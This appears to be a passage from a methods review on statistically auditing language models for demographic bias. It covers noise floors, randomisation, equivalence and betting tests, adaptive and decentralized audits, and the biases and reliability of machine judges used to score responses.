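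For each profile, the researchers subtracted the lowest of the six scores from the highest, then averaged this range over all profiles. They estimated the noise floor by running the audit twice and averaging the difference between the two scores for each request. The average range was about 2.4 times the noise floor, and an early draft presented this as evidence of disparity.

Rolling identical fair dice illustrates the error. The numbers rolled on two dice differ by 1.94 on average. With six dice, the gap between the highest and lowest numbers averages 4.12, more than twice as much, because six rolls have more chances to include a very high or very low number.

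The same reasoning gives the size of the error for model scores:

1. Assume that names have no effect, so the *k* scores for a profile are independent draws from the same distribution. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that a score is at most *x*.
2. A value *x* lies between the lowest and highest scores unless all *k* scores are at or below it, with probability *F*(*x*)ᵏ, or all are above it, with probability (1 − *F*(*x*))ᵏ.
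3. Adding up the remaining probability over all values of *x* gives the average range: ∫ [1 − *F*(*x*)ᵏ − (1 − *F*(*x*))ᵏ] d*x*.
4. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the result is 1.128σ for two scores and 2.534σ for six. Quality-control engineers call these constants *d*₂.
5. The ratio is *d*₂(6) / *d*₂(2) = 2.534 / 1.128, or about 2.25.

A comparison of six groups with two runs should therefore give about 2.25 when there is no disparity at all, which accounts for nearly all of the reported 2.4. The error grows with the number of groups. It also affects the share of profiles for which the decisions are not unanimous, especially if one decision is rare:

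| Groups compared | Inflation of the score range | Inflation of the non-unanimous share, if 10% of decisions are "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| 6 | 2.25 | 2.60 |
| 10 | 2.73 | 3.62 |

Dividing the ratio by 2.25 assumes normally distributed noise. Morla and colleagues avoid this assumption by building a matched floor from the variation they observed between repeats. They simulate six scores that differ only by that variation, take their range, and average the ranges over many simulations. If names have no effect, the observed range divided by this floor should be close to 1.

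Their first version of the matched floor had three further errors. It gave a run with 12 profiles as much weight as one with 24, it pooled noisy profiles with stable ones, and its confidence intervals were for a different statistic from the one reported. All three made a disparity harder to detect. Correcting them raised the median ratio from 0.83 to 0.88 and made the intervals much narrower.

### Spread and order

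The range measures how far apart the six scores are, but not whether the same group consistently scores highest. To check that, the researchers use a randomisation test, which extends the sign-flip test from two names to six groups. They shuffle the group labels within each profile 10,000 times and count how often the shuffled data are at least as uneven as the real data.

To measure unevenness, the researchers calculate each group's average score across profiles and subtract the lowest average from the highest. The test can't use the average range because shuffling labels never changes a profile's highest or lowest score, so every shuffle would match the real result and the *p*-value would always be 1.

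The full study covers 7,909 decisions by three Claude models and Llama 3.1 8B. It reports 34 combinations of model, task and prompt. Two had a range clearly above the noise floor, and four passed the randomisation test after Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but none did both:

| Model, task and prompt | Range relative to floor (95% interval) | Corrected *p*-value of the randomisation test |
|---|---|---|
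| Llama, hiring, reason step by step | 1.89 (1.46 to 3.17) | 0.667 |
| Llama, lending, may ask for more information | 2.40 (1.22 to 13.83) | 1.000 |
| Sonnet, hiring, decide directly | 0.97 (0.86 to 1.09) | 0.003 |
| Llama, hiring, decide directly | 0.79 (0.70 to 0.88) | 0.005 |
| Fable, hiring, simulate a panel | 0.99 (0.88 to 1.15) | 0.011 |
| Sonnet, hiring, simulate a panel | 0.90 (0.77 to 1.12) | 0.042 |

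The two measures disagree because a small, consistent shift hardly affects the range. Suppose repeated scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and one group always loses 2 points. The average range grows only from about 12.7 to 12.8 points. But with 24 profiles and two responses for each, the standard error of a group's average score is 5/√48, or about 0.7 points, so a loss of 2 points is easy to detect.

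The first two rows of the table show the opposite pattern, with scores widely spread but in no consistent order. They are also weak evidence of a wide spread, because Llama's scores were nearly identical on most repeats, which makes its floor very small and the ratio unstable. The researchers advise cautious readers to discount both rows.

Names signalling White men had the lowest average in all four hiring results that passed the randomisation test. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. The ordering also held in a second set of 12 profiles, written after the first. But the test only shows that the labels matter. It does not guard against false positives when the lowest group is picked out afterwards. Of two results that narrowly missed significance, one also had White men lowest, while the other had Black men lowest and a larger gap of 4.5 points.

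The researchers set their analysis plan before analysing the new data and report one departure from it. They had planned to count every test when correcting for multiple comparisons, but some tests used overlapping data, so they later counted only one test per combination. Four results are significant under the revised rule, compared with six under the original and three under a stricter correction.

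### When to believe a null result

Most of the 34 combinations showed no group difference on either measure. Such a result is convincing only if the audit would probably have found any difference large enough to matter.

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest difference a test can reliably detect. In *AgentFairBench*, the hiring test with 24 profiles and two responses per name would detect a shift of 0.8 noise standard deviations in one group 98% of the time, but a shift of 0.5 only 66% of the time. With 36 profiles and three responses per name, it would detect the 0.5 shift 97% of the time.

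Planting a disparity tests whether the pipeline works. Morla and colleagues run their code on a simulated model that takes 25 points off every score for a Black woman's name, and the code has to report a gap. This would expose a serious bug, such as mixed-up labels, but the planted gap is about ten times the size of the real ones. Vohra and Ravikiran's series of progressively smaller disparities is more informative because it shows where detection starts to fail. Planting a change that should have no effect is also useful. Yang and colleagues asked a model whether each patient was male. Swapping the gender in the text changed 87% of the answers, while making the patient a year older had no clear effect on most of their measures.

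The third safeguard is an equivalence test, and *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) explains why it suits compliance audits. With enough data, a model can fail an ordinary significance test over a trivial gap, whereas more data make it easier for a fair model to pass an equivalence test. A model will rarely pass in a small audit, so a claim of equivalence requires a large enough sample, as *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes in a different setting.

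### A null result in pain management

Young and Matthews audited 17 models in 24 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. The models rated patients' pain from 0 to 10 and made decisions about opioids. The patients were men and women of four races, and the researchers compared White men with each of the other seven identities on the same cases. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

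That headline result is weaker than it sounds. Nearly half of the comparisons, 672, used six cases that the researchers had prepared themselves, which were too few for any result to remain significant after correction. The other 714 used 50 cases from Q-Pain, a published set written by a clinician, and provide nearly all the evidence. When the researchers corrected for only the seven comparisons within each configuration and outcome, six differences were significant, all favouring Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids to Black men about ten percentage points more often than to White men.

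Giving paired requests the same sampling seed was meant to cancel some of the noise. Across the configurations where this could matter, an answer changed with the patient's identity about 11% less often when the seeds matched than when they differed. The benefit was substantial for most models that answered without reasoning. Half of the seeded configurations showed no benefit, including every one with reasoning switched on or set to high effort. Presumably, once two long chains of reasoning have diverged, the same random draws no longer produce similar text.

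Matching seeds across patients can also produce a mismatched floor, if the floor is measured with different seeds. When the prompt stated race and sex, Ministral 3 14B changed its decision on strong opioids in 17.1% of comparisons between identical requests with different seeds, but in only 7.6% of comparisons between different patients with the same seed. Comparing these two rates would wrongly suggest that changing the patient made the model more consistent. With different seeds for the two patients, the rate was 18.8%, close to the floor. Across all configurations and outcomes, changing both the patient and the seed altered the answer more often than changing the seed alone by a median of only half a percentage point.

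The equivalence tests separate a strong null result from a weak one. For pain ratings, the researchers set a margin of one point, half of what patients with chronic pain consider an important change, and all 574 differences were within it. That margin is wide for a comparison between groups, but 237 of the 238 differences in the Q-Pain cases were also within a quarter of a point.

The opioid results are much less certain. For offering an opioid, 229 of the 238 Q-Pain differences were within ten percentage points, but only 170 were within five. For high doses, only 118 were within five. Covering every difference would require a margin of about 16 points for both outcomes. The first study used only the six cases, and its data could not exclude differences of about 20 points.

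Some of the equivalence comes from answers that had little room to change. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on Q-Pain offered an opioid to at least 95% of the White men, so they could hardly have offered one to other groups more often. Llama 3.2 3B gave each of the six cases one fixed pain rating, whoever the patient was. In a pilot, the prompt included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied it in 61% to 100% of responses. An audit with those prompts would have found equal treatment without testing the models' judgement, so the researchers removed the rating.

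The result for one configuration is also a poor guide to the result for another. Across configurations, the share of White men who received the high dose ranged from 6% to 93%. That share rose by about 25 percentage points when the researchers used Gemma 3 12B through a commercial service instead of running a compressed copy on their own machine, although the prompt format and serving software also changed.

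Young and Matthews label their analysis exploratory. They did not preregister it, and they finalized the hypotheses after seeing the first study's results. They added the equivalence tests after reviewers had read a first draft. An equivalence test limits the chance of wrongly finding equivalence to 5% only if the margin was fixed in advance. The researchers report several margins, and the smallest one that covers every difference, so readers can apply their own standard, but this doesn't restore the 5% limit.

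The researchers also looked at interim results while testing the analysis script for the second study. One corrected *p*-value moved from 6.4% to 4.4% between two interim runs, although its data had not changed, because all the comparisons shared one stream of random numbers. They then gave each comparison its own stream and used more random draws. The change was sensible and they disclosed it, but they made it after seeing a result cross the 5% threshold. The six differences in favour of Black patients and the absence of a disadvantage in opioid decisions are therefore hypotheses to test in a new, preregistered audit.

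## Choosing queries and stopping times as the answers come in

Young and Matthews looked at interim results only to test their script, but an auditor on a tight budget has stronger reasons to look. If the first 200 résumés already show a large gap, paying for the other 600 seems wasteful. If the gap appears only in résumés with a career break, it makes sense to send more of those. In both cases, the auditor uses earlier answers to decide what data to collect next. Ordinary *p*-values and confidence intervals are then no longer correct, because they are calculated as if the sample had been fixed in advance.

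### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose the names make no difference, and the auditor sends the 800 résumés in ten batches of 80. After each batch, they test all the data so far at the 5% level and stop if the result is significant. The *p*-value drifts up and down as data arrive, and every look gives it another chance to be below 5%. Ten independent tests would carry a 40% risk of a false alarm. These tests share data, so the risk is lower, but it is still about 19%. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives this figure for medical trials, along with the stricter level for each test that brings the overall risk back to 5%:

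| Number of tests | Overall risk if each test uses the 5% level | Level per test for an overall risk of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

The risk grows with the number of looks. In a simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), it reached 37.6% after 100 looks, and an auditor with an unlimited budget would be certain to get a significant result eventually. Pocock's correction prevents this, but the auditor has to choose the number of looks in advance.

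### Betting on the next pair

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that needs no schedule for checking results. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and, before each matched pair of responses comes back, bets that the model will favour Emily. If names make no difference, the bets are fair, so the stake averages 1 whenever the auditor stops. An auditor who stops on reaching 20 can therefore get there at most one time in twenty, because otherwise the average would exceed 1. Rejecting "no difference" when the stake reaches 20 thus carries at most a 5% risk of a false alarm, even if the auditor checks after every pair. This guarantee is known as Ville's inequality. For a significance level α, the threshold is 1/α.

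After each pair, the auditor multiplies the stake by this factor:

1 + λ(*Y*₁ − *Y*₂)

Here *Y*₁ is 1 if Emily gets an interview and 0 if she doesn't, *Y*₂ is the same for Lakisha, and λ is the share of the stake at risk. With λ at 0.4, the auditor multiplies the stake by 1.4 if only Emily gets an interview and by 0.6 if only Lakisha does. As in McNemar's test, pairs with the same outcome change nothing. These are three possible results from 15 pairs with differing outcomes:

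| Pairs favouring Emily and Lakisha | Final stake | Betting test | One-sided McNemar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 2 | 1.4¹³ × 0.6² = 28.6 | Rejects | *p* = 0.4%, rejects |
| 12 and 3 | 1.4¹² × 0.6³ = 12.2 | Does not reject | *p* = 1.8%, rejects |
| 11 and 4 | 1.4¹¹ × 0.6⁴ = 5.2 | Does not reject | *p* = 5.9%, does not reject |

A McNemar test with a fixed sample would reject at 12 to 3, but the betting test does not, because it must allow the auditor to stop at any time. In about a quarter of the possible orders of these 15 pairs, the betting test would have reached its threshold of 20 along the way, for instance after nine straight pairs in Emily's favour, and the auditor would have stopped there. Tests of this kind gave false alarms in only about 2% of runs in the simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, so they are stricter than the 5% limit requires.

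In return, the auditor may keep adding pairs. If the next two differing pairs also favour Emily, the stake rises from 12.2 to 24 and the test rejects. Adding pairs and retesting after a non-significant McNemar test would be peeking, which raises the chance of a false positive.

This bet can detect only an advantage for Emily. To detect an advantage in either direction, the auditor runs two opposite bets and rejects if either one reaches 40, so a split of 13 to 2 is no longer enough to reject.

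The size of the bet, λ, matters too. If 70% of the differing pairs favour Emily, a λ of 0.4 is ideal, and the stake takes roughly 36 such pairs to reach 20. If the true share is 60%, the stake tends to shrink at that λ and may never reach 20. Chugg and colleagues therefore recalculate λ before each pair from the earlier outcomes, which preserves the guarantee because the auditor still sets each bet before seeing the result. With this rule the test eventually detects any constant difference, but by their bound, halving the difference makes the wait at least four times as long.

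They tried the method on credit, census and insurance data, with ordinary classifiers in place of language models. The betting test kept to its false alarm rate and nearly always needed fewer observations than repeated batch tests with a comparable rate. An audit can still use up its query budget before it detects a small difference. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) applies a betting test to services that may secretly substitute one language model for another. The test stopped early when the substitution was easy to detect, but in the hardest case it reached a decision in only about 1% of runs of 200 queries. A stake that never reaches 20 therefore doesn't show equal treatment. An auditor who wants to know how large the gap might be can turn the bets into an interval, as *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) explains. The auditor bets against every candidate value in both directions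 and keeps the values that no bet has rejected. The interval is valid at every point in the audit.

The plan must still fix the scoring rule, the direction of the bet, the significance level and the rule for setting λ. It must also specify how the auditor draws the résumés, because fifty repeats of one résumé can produce a misleading result in a betting test as easily as in any other test. The auditor avoids this problem by drawing résumés at random, averaging the repeats of each one and betting once on each average.

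### Sending more of the interesting cases

Choosing which items to send can distort the estimate. Suppose 100 of the 800 résumés have a career break, and the name changes the scores of those résumés by 10 points and has no effect on the rest. The average gap across all 800 is 1.25 points. An auditor who notices the pattern and spends half of the requests on résumés with career breaks will measure an average gap of 5 points.

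Chugg and colleagues' remedy is to select items at random with known probabilities and then reweight the responses. An item's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the requests. Résumés with a career break make up 12.5% of the pool and 50% of the requests, so they get a weight of 0.25, and the others get 1.75. The weighted average is again 1.25 points. The auditor may change the probabilities as answers come in, but every résumé must always have some chance of selection, and very uneven probabilities slow the test down.

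Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, test whether a model does badly on any sizeable subgroup of cases, rather than on average. The auditor may use all the earlier answers to pick each subgroup, and bets that the model's accuracy there is below a threshold. One experiment used a language model that extracted social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% depending on the category. An automated auditor that did not know the categories learned to concentrate on the weak ones. In a simulation where the auditor knew the weak subgroup from the start, 15 to 25 observations could be enough to show that accuracy there was below the threshold.

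Passing such an audit is much weaker evidence about a model than failing it. In the simulations, auditors with a poor search strategy often passed models that had a planted weakness. The plan has to fix the accuracy threshold, the smallest subgroup that counts (5% of cases in these experiments) and the search budget. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully declare the search unsuccessful before that budget runs out.

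### Letting a small model pick the queries

*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) still estimates a value for the whole pool, using a small model as a stand-in for the audited one. Its main example is a model that scores comments for toxicity. The model's AUC for a group is the probability that it scores a random toxic comment about that group above a random harmless one, and the audit estimates the difference in AUC between two groups. The auditor needs a pool of texts, here about 50,000, that people have already labelled for toxicity and group. These are ordinary comments rather than matched pairs, so the difference in AUC may partly reflect other differences between the two sets of comments.

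The method works like this:

1. Query the audited model on one text from each combination of group and label, and record the scores.
2. Keep as possible every version of BERT, a small language model from 2018, whose scores are within 0.01 of all the recorded ones. Any of these surrogates might match the audited model on the rest of the pool.
3. Train one surrogate to make the AUC gap as large as it can be within that limit, and another to make it as small as it can be. Their gaps are the upper and lower bounds, and the midpoint is the estimate.
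4. Score the unqueried texts with both surrogates and send the 16 on which they disagree most, adjusting the choice to keep the mix of groups and labels close to the pool's.
5. Add the new scores and return to step 2 until the bounds are close enough together.

The researchers compared this with stratified sampling, which draws texts at random but keeps each group's share fixed. They also tested a hybrid that draws texts by stratified sampling but estimates the gap from the surrogates' bounds. These are the average numbers of queries each method needed:

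| Audited model | Target error | Stratified sampling | Hybrid | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | 0.02 | 5,956 | 457 | 144 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.05 | 452 | 137 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 1,748 | 512 | 340 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 212 | 210 | 148 |

The headline result is a 41-fold reduction in queries, from 5,956 to 144, but most of it comes from the surrogates' bounds and not from the choice of queries. The toxicity classifier was also an easy case, because the researchers had built a severe bias into it by flipping labels in its training data, which produced an AUC gap of about 0.14. GPT-4.1-mini, which predicted people's occupations from short biographies at temperature zero, had a natural gap between men and women of only 0.02 to 0.045. A target error of 0.05 is meaningless for that model, because an auditor could meet it by reporting a gap of zero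 without sending any queries.

A real auditor would also find it harder to know when to stop. The researchers had scored the whole pool and knew the true gap, so instead of using the stopping rule in step 5, they counted queries until the average error over 20 runs fell below the target. An auditor who doesn't know the true gap has to rely on the bounds. In the toxicity audit, the bounds contained the true gap at least 95% of the time, but for GPT-4.1-mini they contained it only 33% to 37% of the time. Hartmann and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between BERT and the much larger model, and they advise against treating the bounds as a guarantee in such cases. Reweighting can't correct the estimate either, because texts on which the surrogates agree have almost no chance of being selected.

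The method needs fewer queries but more computing time, at 17 to 40 seconds per query on a powerful graphics card. Requests to hosted models are often cheap, as in the pain audit, so the method is useful mainly where access is slow, expensive or capped. The plan should fix the pool, the labels, the surrogate and its training settings, the batch size and the stopping rule. Training settings are included because they can change the results considerably. In a tuning experiment, changing the number of training passes raised the share of runs that reached an error of 0.02 from 56% to 88%.

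### Pooling results with auditors who may lie

Auditors can also get more from a limited number of queries by sharing the work. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called Auditopus for organizations, such as hospitals or employers, that each hold a small, private and possibly unrepresentative set of cases. The system measures the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions. Each auditor shares only four counts: the number of queries about each group and the number of positive decisions for each group. Adding up these counts gives the same result that one auditor with all the cases would get, but averaging the auditors' separate differences may not.

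Simple addition is easy to sabotage, because an auditor who secretly works for the model's provider can invent counts without sending a single query. Auditopus therefore spreads the audit over many rounds of 300 queries per auditor. After each round, every honest auditor compares each participant's new counts with that participant's own earlier ones. The comparison covers the share of queries about the first group and the rate of positive decisions in each group. The largest of the three deviations, *S*, measured in standard deviations and capped at 8, determines how much the new counts matter:

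weight = 1 / (1 + *S*)²

This catches a dishonest auditor who keeps adjusting their counts to cancel out the honest ones. If an auditor reports 75 positive decisions out of 150 in one round and 150 out of 150 in the next, *S* reaches its cap and the new counts get 1/81 of full weight. The system doesn't penalize honest auditors for having unusual cases, because it never compares them with anyone else.

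The researchers simulated audits with 20 honest auditors and between 1 and 19 dishonest ones, and the true gap was always outside the "fair" band of ±0.05. With simple addition, the audit wrongly declared the model fair in 97% of runs on both a set of biographies and a set of online comments. Auditopus cut this to 3% for the biographies and 26% for the comments. All the remaining errors came from gaps close to the band. In the hardest case, where the true gap was 0.060, Auditopus gave the wrong verdict in 78% of the runs with dishonest auditors and in 50% of the runs where everyone was honest. Simple addition gives exactly the right answer when everyone is honest, so Auditopus caused the errors in the all-honest runs. It leaves an honest batch that is off by one standard deviation by chance with only a quarter of its weight.

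A dishonest auditor who invents false rates at the start and sticks to them could be a bigger problem than one who adapts. Their results would look perfectly consistent, so the formula would soon give their counts more weight than those of an honest auditor, whose batches vary by chance. Biswas and colleagues respond that such a liar can't adjust to cancel out the honest counts, but their experiments include only liars who do adjust. They also assume that dishonest auditors don't coordinate with each other.

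In Auditopus, the participants have to agree in advance on who takes part, which cases each auditor holds, the number of queries per round, the number of rounds and the width of the fair band. They can't safely stop early. In one test with only honest auditors, the estimated gap was −0.151 after the first round and reached the true value of −0.228 only when every auditor had used all their cases, because small sets count as much as large ones in the early rounds. Auditopus also has no significance level or confidence interval, so an audit that ended as soon as the estimate entered the fair band would have no known error rate.

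## Scoring responses by machine

Auditopus adds up counts of positive decisions, so someone must first sort the responses into positive and negative. This is easy when a model answers "yes" or "no". But models also write advice, references and stories, and auditing such text requires a rule for turning each response into a number. Auditors often have to apply the rule thousands of times, and most use software to do it.

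### Four kinds of scorer

| Scorer | What it takes in | What it returns | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact parsing | A response in a required format | The number or option in the response | The answer is in another format or place |
| Keyword rule | Any text, and a list of words | A count, or a yes or no | Negation, double meanings, phrases missing from the list |
| Trained classifier | Any text | A probability for each of a few fixed labels | Text unlike its training examples, or biased labels in those examples |
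| Judge | The text, a written rubric and often the original request | A label or score, with a reason if the rubric asks for one | Rubric wording, order, length, a new version of the judge |

Anyone can rerun exact parsing and get the same scores, but it can create a gap between names even when the model rates them the same. The plan for the résumé audit takes the first whole number from 1 to 5 in the response as the rating. If the model writes "Her 3 years of experience earn her a 4", the rule records a 3. A model that mentions years of experience more often under one name would then seem to rate that name differently. Asking for the rating on its own line and testing the rule on pilot responses is safer.

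Keyword rules fail in a similar way. A rule that treats "sorry" as a refusal will misclassify "I'm sorry you lost your job", even if a page of help follows. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) suggest a mix of measures for open-ended advice. These include vocabulary variety, the rate of hedging words, a checklist of required information that a judge ticks off, and any figure the model recommends, such as a salary. They want auditors to choose the measures in advance.

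Classifiers used to score responses can themselves be biased. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which classifiers flagged African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other text. An auditor who used such a classifier to compare responses in two dialects would partly be measuring the classifier's bias.

Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, measured how much the scoring rule alone can change results. Twelve models answered 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, and Pall scored the same answers once by matching them to a reference text and once with a judge. Text matching can reject "19,000 crore" when the reference is "Rs. 19,000 crore". The two model rankings had a correlation of −0.273. With only twelve models, that figure is very uncertain (the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere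 from about −0.7 to 0.4), but it gives no sign that the two rules rank models similarly.

One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, came last under text matching, with 75% correct. The judge accepted 94% of the answers that failed text matching, and the model tied for first place under a third rule, which counted an answer as correct if it passed either method. Answer length did not predict which rejected answers the judge would accept once Pall allowed for the task and the model. The models also had different limits on answer length, which may have contributed to the difference between the scoring methods. Pall doesn't call either rule correct, and text matching is the better measure if the answers feed into software that needs an exact format.

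The study compares models, not groups of people, but the same thing could happen between groups whenever the form of a response varies with the name.

### A rubric for a judge

Suppose the audited model advises users who have received a job offer, and the auditor wants to know whether it gives Emily bolder advice than Lakisha. A rubric for the judge might read:

> How firmly does the response advise the user to ask for a higher salary?
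>
> 2: It advises asking, and names a figure or a range.
> 1: It advises asking, but names no figure.
> 0: It advises accepting the offer.
> N: It gives no advice either way.
> R: It declines to help.
>
> Score only what the response advises. Ignore its length, tone and spelling. Quote the sentence you based the score on.

Under the rubric, the judge records what a single response contains, not whether it is biased. The auditor then looks for bias by comparing the scores under the two names. The quotation lets a person check a score in seconds.

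If a rubric has several criteria, it is better to score each in a separate request. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found that, in essay grading, sub-scores given in one request tend to reflect the same overall impression, known as the halo effect. Separate requests roughly halved this effect.

Blinding keeps the judge from reacting to the group directly. A script replaces the name with "the user", gives each response a random code, and sends the responses in random order. It also removes the name of the audited model, because the coding agents tested by Betley and colleagues graded texts higher when the label named a more capable model. If the audit concerns stereotypes in stories, however, the judge may need the names and pronouns as evidence.

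Some auditors have the judge compare two responses side by side, which can pick up small differences, but the verdict may depend on which response comes first. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) reversed the order of the two answers on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed its verdict 32% of the time, and MiniMax-M2.7, a much more accurate judge, did so 14.7% of the time. Harmless filler text also swayed both judges, though it affected MiniMax-M2.7 much less.

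Suppose a judge picks whichever response comes first in 15 of every 100 pairs and follows the content in the other 85, which split evenly. If Emily's response always comes first, she wins 57.5% of the comparisons and Lakisha wins 42.5%, a 15-point gap caused only by position. Randomizing the order removes the gap on average. Judging every pair in both orders also identifies the 15 pairs, because their two verdicts contradict each other, and the plan can specify that these count as ties.

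The judge's verdict also needs parsing, and a careless rule for handling parsing failures can distort the result. Yang, Hou and Yang had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and the accuracy of some pairs rose by about 30 percentage points. But their software recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for option A and didn't save the original text. They acknowledge that they therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from debate. In a fairness audit where option A is always Emily, the same rule would turn every parsing failure into a vote for her.

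### Why a jury of judges adds little

A majority vote of several judges can correct one judge's errors only if the judges make different mistakes. If they all give the same wrong answer to a question, the majority vote will be wrong too.

Yang, Hou and Yang describe this with a simple model. Let *p* be the share of questions on which a single vote is correct, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of two votes on the same question. The probability of a correct vote, *q*, varies from question to question and follows a beta distribution:

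*q* ~ Beta(*ps*, (1 − *p*)*s*), where *s* = 1/ρ − 1

When ρ is close to 1, *q* is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the votes on a question are almost all right or almost all wrong. The jury's accuracy is the average probability of a correct majority, which for three votes is the average of 3*q*² − 2*q*³. Here is what the model predicts for a judge that is right 80% of the time:

| Votes | Accuracy if errors are independent | Accuracy if ρ = 0.7 |
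|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 80.5% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 80.7% |

A ρ of 0.7 is realistic. On LLMBar, repeated votes by the same MiniMax model had correlations of 0.66 to 0.71, and those by the Qwen3 models had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Formulas that assumed independence misestimated the accuracy of these juries by a median of about eight points on LLMBar, while the model above was off by less than one point.

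Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent, so five matching verdicts can provide little more evidence than one. An auditor may still want judges from several developers, because their disagreements help identify responses that a person should read.

### First-person fairness in ChatGPT

Résumé audits measure how a model treats someone the user is assessing. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) instead examined first-person fairness, or how a chatbot treats its users. ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and can retain it across conversations, so the researchers varied the name and kept the request the same. The study covered two genders, four racial and ethnic groups, 66 tasks and six models.

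The researchers could hardly avoid using a machine judge, because they wanted to analyse millions of real requests without having staff read private chats. They had GPT-4o read the transcripts and report only overall patterns. GPT-4o also compared pairs of responses written for different names and assessed whether the difference reflected a harmful stereotype, without being shown which names had produced which response.

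OpenAI found no difference in the general quality of answers. The judge flagged harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and up to about 1% for some subjects with older models. Long, open-ended tasks had the highest rates, led by "Write a story".

OpenAI checked the judge by having people rate a set of public chats as well. The judge agreed with the human raters more than 90% of the time on gender, and less often on race and ethnicity. It reported fewer harmful stereotypes about race than about gender, but this may be because it was worse at detecting them. OpenAI acknowledges that the judge's accuracy and the definition of a harmful stereotype both need work.

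Even agreement above 90% is weak evidence that a judge can detect stereotypes when they are so rare. If people found a stereotype in one response in a thousand, a judge that never reported any would agree with them 99.9% of the time. The strength of the evidence depends on how many stereotypes were in the checked sample and how many of those the judge found.

### How developers score political even-handedness

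OpenAI made the method part of its standard tests and still listed a first-person fairness evaluation in the July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6. (A system card is the report on testing and safety that a developer publishes with a model.) Anthropic included two related tests in its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5: BBQ, whose multiple-choice answers need no judge, and a test of political even-handedness.

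Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the first automated version of the even-handedness test. It used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair came from opposing political sides. For example, one asked for an essay defending Democratic health policy and the other for an essay defending the Republican alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each pair of responses on three criteria: whether both were equally thorough and helpful, whether they acknowledged the other side, and whether the model refused. On the first criterion, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

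A company that uses its own model to grade itself and its rivals has a conflict of interest, so Anthropic repeated part of the grading with other judges. On individual pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. Chance could account for much of this agreement. If two judges each called 90% of the pairs even-handed, roughly the average score of the six models, they would agree on 82% of the pairs by chance alone.

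The disagreements also followed a pattern. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two judges differed most on Llama 4, the model with the lowest score. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response politely called the issue complex and never did what the user had asked, or in which one side got a clearer and more persuasive essay. Claude failed such pairs. Both judges had the same rubric but weighed its parts differently, so part of Llama 4's low score depends on which interpretation one prefers.

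OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five questions per topic, each written from a different political perspective. OpenAI wrote reference responses to show what an objective answer looks like, and used them to develop the rubric. It then identified five measurable forms of bias by studying how models had responded. Studying responses is a sensible way to discover what to measure, but a rubric built from one set of responses needs to be tested on a new set for the test to be fair.

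### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable to the extent that it agrees with itself and with other judges, and valid to the extent that its scores match what people mean by the thing it is supposed to measure. A judge that labels every response "no stereotype" is perfectly reliable but has no validity. Reliability is much easier to demonstrate because it needs no human labels, which may be why researchers often use it as a substitute for validity.

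In Sunkavalli's preregistered audit from August 2026, twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is marked from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays that two trained people had marked. Each judge scored each of its essays at least three times.

Each judge was consistent enough that one score, or the average of two, met a common standard of reliability. But some judges scored much higher than others. On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points. On the English essays, the spread between judges was 15% to 33% of the scale, whereas the two trained people differed by about 1%. That comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because it sets the extremes of eleven judges against a single pair of people,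 but on a fairer measure the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much.

The usual check, correlation with the human scores, would not have revealed this because it ignores the general level of the scores. All twelve judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. A judge that took 200 points off every essay's original mark would still correlate perfectly with the original marks.

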